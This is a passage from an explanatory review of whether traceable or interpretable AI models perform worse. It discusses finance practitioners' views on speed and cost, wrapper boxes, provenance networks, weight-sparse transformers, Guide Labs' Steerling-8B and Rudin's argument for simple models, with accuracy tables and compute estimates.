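For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, mostly at European institutions, between April and November 2025. They asked them to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Participants generally treated accuracy and compliance as essential, and cost and speed as practical limits, though these limits could still be decisive. One participant said, "if we don't have the budget for that, it will simply not fly."

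Computing demands mattered most to participants who worked at a large scale. One who worked at a small scale found that running explanations was no major computing burden, while another, who handled larger volumes, had to watch how often the software called the model. A third singled out counterfactual explanations, which look for a change to the input that would reverse a decision, because that search takes a lot of computing in a big model.

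How quickly people needed results depended on their job. A participant who worked on development was happy to run a calculation overnight. Financial crime investigators had one to three days to clear a case, and customer service staff had much less time. One participant thought nobody would use a tool that took an hour.

The interviews covered explanations in general, and participants who named a technique mostly talked about feature scores and counterfactuals. Still, their deadlines suggest where training data attribution could be used. An auditor could wait overnight for LoGra to search a billion tokens, but a clerk with a customer on the phone would need an answer during the call.

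Post-hoc methods leave the deployed model's predictions unchanged, and they don't slow it down if they run later or on separate machines. A customer waits longer only if the bank shows the explanation with the decision or runs both on the same overloaded hardware. In the example with the 50-millisecond model, a simple heat map would delay the answer by a tenth of a second, and integrated gradients could delay it by most of a minute.

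Tracing could still make a model worse indirectly. Collecting gradients over the whole training set takes about as much computing as another epoch of training, so a developer with a fixed budget might have to cut training short.

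## Does a model built to be traceable perform worse?

A bank that doubts its post-hoc traces could replace its model with one designed to tie each prediction to training examples or to readable steps. Such a model might perform worse in three ways. It could take longer to answer, keeping customers waiting. It could be less accurate, so the bank would refuse more people who would have repaid. Or it could need more computing during training to reach the same ability, so a bank with a fixed budget would get a weaker model. A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

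### Wrapper boxes

The cheapest design changes only the last step of a network. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, train a language model to classify texts in the usual way and then set its final layer aside. They run all the training texts through the remaining layers and store the numbers that come out, which act as a summary of each text. A classic classifier then makes the predictions from these numbers. They tried three kinds:

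- Nearest neighbours finds the five training texts with the most similar numbers and takes a majority vote.
- A decision tree sends the new text to a leaf and predicts the most common class among the training texts there.
- Clustering divides the training texts into as many clusters as there are classes, and gives the new text the label of the nearest cluster.

Each prediction therefore follows from a known set of training texts. A person can read all five texts when the model uses nearest neighbours, but a cluster can contain thousands. In one test, a single cluster held 5,154 harmless statements and 26 toxic ones.

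The researchers used two tasks. One was to recognise toxic statements, with 6,980 training examples. The other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with about 549,000 training pairs. These are the percentages of new cases that each classifier got right:

| Task | Network | Original | Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
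| Toxic statements | BART-large | 80.9 | 81.6 | 81.2 | 79.9 |
| | DeBERTa-large | 82.8 | 83.7 | 82.6 | 82.2 |
| | Flan-T5-large | 81.4 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| Sentence pairs | BART-large | 90.3 | 90.4 | 89.4 | 87.5 |
| | DeBERTa-large | 91.8 | 91.0 | 91.9 | 90.9 |
| | Flan-T5-large | 90.9 | 90.2 | 90.9 | 90.7 |

The largest loss was 2.8 percentage points, and some wrappers did slightly better than the network they came from. Su and colleagues also compared precision, recall and a combination of the two. By their p-values, 7 of the 36 comparisons on toxic statements and 13 of the 36 on sentence pairs showed a statistically significant difference. (They report 12.5% and 27%, but they divide by 48 comparisons and their tables contain 36.) They trained each network only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

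DeBERTa-large caught 73.9% of the toxic statements, but the decision tree built on it caught 62.1%, though with fewer false alarms. This change isn't visible from accuracy alone. The drop in detection may have little to do with traceability, since a logistic regression (an ordinary weighted sum) fitted to the same numbers caught 64.1%.

The wrapper doesn't imitate the original network and sometimes disagrees with it, so the examples explain only the wrapper's own predictions. Even for those, the explanation is exact only for the last step, because all the training texts helped to shape the earlier layers, which stay the same when someone deletes a neighbour. Su and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also counted how many texts they had to delete to reverse a nearest-neighbour prediction. Each prediction uses only five texts, but the median for toxic statements was 211, because the next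 nearest text, which replaces a deleted one, usually has the same label.

Storage is modest at this scale. DeBERTa-large produces 1,024 numbers per text, so at 4 bytes each, the numbers for the sentence pairs take up about 2.3 GB. The tree and the clusters can make predictions without the training texts, but showing those texts as explanations requires keeping them.

Su and colleagues don't report how quickly the wrappers answer, and say only that some may be faster than the original network and others slower. DeBERTa-large has about 300 million parameters in its main layers and uses each about once per token, so processing a 30-token sentence pair takes roughly 9 billion multiplications. Comparing the result with all 549,000 stored texts adds about 0.56 billion, or 6%. With a billion stored texts, the comparison would take over 100 times as many multiplications as running the network, unless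 the software searched only part of the collection.

The researchers also built wrappers on four larger language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the wrappers did much better than the models alone. But the wrappers had learned from labelled examples, while the models alone had to answer without any, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether traceability hurts performance.

### Provenance networks

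A wrapper looks up similar examples in a stored collection. In *Provenance Networks*, Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025) instead train the network itself to identify a training example. The network has one output for each training image, just as an ordinary classifier has one for each class.

In the simplest version, the network learns only to name each training image by its number, and its prediction for a new image is the class of the training image it names. This ties the prediction closely to an example, but the network can learn to tell 50,000 photographs apart without learning what they have in common. On CIFAR-10, it named 99.7% of the training images correctly but classified only 30.3% of new images correctly. A looser version of the task swapped an image's number during training, with probability $\alpha$, for that of a random image from the same class. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the network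 named 47.3% of the training images correctly and classified 65.1% of new images correctly.

A second version has two sets of outputs, one for the class and one for the image number, which share some of the earlier layers. It classifies much better, but the class no longer depends on which image the network names. The network can choose the number from the whole training set or, to make the task easier, only from images of the predicted class. These are the shares of training images that it named correctly:

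| Dataset | Training images | Images per class | Choosing from all images | Choosing within the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 60,000 | 6,000 | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 60,000 | 6,000 | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 89.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 500 | 40.3% | 99.2% |
| Stanford Dogs | 12,000 | 100 | 84.5% | 46.1% |

Grouping by class made the method work on CIFAR-100 but greatly reduced its accuracy on the dogs. Kayyam and colleagues say that accuracy falls as the training set grows, but their direct evidence is slight. Accuracy was 100% with half of the digits and 98.2% with all of them. Size can't be the only difficulty, since CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are equally large. The other remedy they suggest is to train on a smaller, representative selection. Trained on 30% of the digits, the network still classified 98.9% of new digits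 correctly.

The percentages in the table measure memory, because the network had seen all of these images. For a new image, no training image is the correct answer, but we can check whether the one the network names belongs to the right class. In a network trained on half of the digits, the named image showed the right digit for 69.9% of new images, while the class outputs were right for 99.0%. For this test, the network evidently chose from all classes. Even a named image of the right class may have had no effect on the prediction.

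The number outputs also require many parameters. In the simplest version for digits, the final layer has 2,048 × 60,000 weights, or 123 million of the network's 129 million parameters. With a billion training examples, the same layer would have 2 trillion weights. Choosing within the class reduced the whole network to 8.7 million parameters.

Kayyam and colleagues varied how many layers the two tasks shared, which gives some idea of how much naming lowers accuracy. When the tasks shared only the first layer, networks of four sizes classified 89.5% to 91.4% of new clothing images correctly. When the tasks shared nearly every layer, accuracy was 0.4 to 1.5 points lower.

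### Transformers with few connections

Wrapper boxes and provenance networks leave the inside of the network as hard to read as before. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the inside readable. They trained small language models on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in each layer and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to follow.

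They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still did well. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary "dense" models that predict code equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and a later attention layer copies the kind to the end of the text. In another circuit, the model measures how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models. Using a path to predict a new failure correctly is good evidence that the path is real, but the researchers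 chose these circuits because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Some of the gap comes from inefficient software and from units that stop working during training, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. For a given total size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Making the model larger improved both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

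Sparsity does not make everything readable either. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single weights, had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters, and tested the rules on new text. By their strictest standard, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a rule that held up, against 0.4% in Pythia-70M, a dense model trained on different text. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same design and training text, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

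Developers don't have to deploy the sparse model, however. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's unit for the kind of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, which made the dense model more likely to use the other mark. If this works on larger models, researchers could study the sparse model in place of the dense one, which would keep its speed and ability.

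### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, takes a middle course. Its language model has 8 billion parameters and an ordinary, opaque transformer inside. Just before the output, the model has to express its internal state $h$ as a sum of readable and unreadable parts. If $W_y$ holds the output weights for the token $y$, the token's score is

$$\ell_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y + \hat{u}^\top W_y + \varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

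Here $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of about 33,000 named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is a weighted sum of about 100,000 concepts that the model learned on its own, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. If a named concept such as "dessert" contributes 2 points to a token's score of 10, removing that contribution leaves exactly 8.

Guide Labs' announcement of its model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from concepts. This figure includes concepts without names, so it overstates the share that a person can read. In a forum thread also titled *Steerling-8B*, a pseudonymous commenter doubted that the attributed concepts drive the model's decisions. The sum guarantees that the concepts affect the score, but not that their names are right. The company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives the example of a concept called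 "sports" that also carries information about gender. The transformer layers that set how active each concept is also remain unexplained.

All the performance figures come from the developer. The technical report puts the model within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. These models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the concepts' effect on performance. The February announcement also reports that the model scores higher on average than LLaMA2-7B and DeepSeek-7B, both from 2023.

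Guide Labs provides more relevant evidence from a series of smaller models, which it trained with and without concepts over a thousandfold range of compute. The company describes the penalty as a small, fixed offset in the "scaling exponents". Whether the penalty itself is fixed depends on what the exponents measure. If they only describe how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data, the penalty may well be fixed. If they describe how fast the loss falls as compute increases, a fixed difference between them produces a growing penalty. Suppose the loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.050 without concepts and −0.048 with them. If two models start out level, after a thousandfold increase in compute the one with concepts would need 33% more compute to match the other.

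Labelling the concepts also takes computing, because Guide Labs ran a separate model with 0.6 billion parameters over 1.5 trillion tokens of text. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter per token, and training one takes six. The labelling therefore adds about 3% to the computing needed to train Steerling-8B, not counting the work of drawing up the list of concepts.

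The link to training data is weaker than the link to concepts. The labelling model turned 11 billion passages into lists of numbers, which a search uses to find the passages most similar to an output. Compressing each list from 4,096 bytes to 64 keeps the index to 808 GB. The announcement presents the results as the training data that "drove" the output. The technical report claims only that the passages are similar to the output, and explicitly not that they caused it, which is more accurate. The search resembles Gecko, so it may miss the passages that affect the model most. Outsiders can't easily test it, because the software package Guide Labs published doesn't directly support training data attribution.

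### Rudin's argument

Vilone and Longo described accuracy and explainability as inversely correlated. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had already argued that this need not be so, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Her main evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous convictions. She argued that simple models often do about as well as neural networks on such data once the columns are sensibly prepared. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. On records from a county in Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

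Rudin also had a theoretical reason to expect this. When many different models fit the data almost equally well, which researchers call the Rashomon effect, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to read. Guide Labs uses the same effect to criticise post-hoc methods, since two models with the same accuracy can have contradictory explanations. Rudin concludes that people should look for a readable model before settling for an opaque one. This is good advice for a bank with a dozen fields on its application form, and it takes little effort to try.

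The argument is harder to apply to language and images, where the raw columns are single tokens or pixels that mean little on their own. Rudin thought that designers could build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but she did not claim that three rules would be enough. Su and colleagues note that classic models tend to do worse than neural networks, so they put classic models on top of a network. Their results fit Rudin's argument, because once the network has turned a text into a thousand meaningful numbers, a simple classifier does about as well as the network's own last layer. But producing those numbers takes a network nobody can read. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that capable models do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply, in which case no readable model of similar ability would exist.

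### Which kind of performance suffers?

Most of these designs lose little speed by being traceable. Steerling-8B's concepts account for 4% of its parameters, so they should add only a few percent to the work for each token, and the search for training data can be run only when somebody asks for it. Sparse transformers are the exception. If the bank's 50-millisecond model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing on the same hardware, the customer would wait 5 to 50 seconds.

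A classifier loses little accuracy if only its last step has to be traceable. The serious losses came when one set of outputs had to both identify every training image and classify new ones. Storing examples was not the cause, since a wrapper can keep gigabytes of them without making any prediction worse. These results come from models that choose among a few classes, and may not hold for a model that writes whole paragraphs.

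The claim that traceable models perform worse is strongest when models are compared at equal training compute. The loss seems to depend on how much of the path through the model has to be readable. Steerling-8B has one layer of readable concepts, and its developer reports a small to moderate loss. The sparse transformers have readable connections throughout, and they need at least 100 times as much training compute to reach the same capability. Neither figure includes tracing an output to the data that caused it, because Steerling-8B finds only similar passages and the sparse transformers have no link to their training data.
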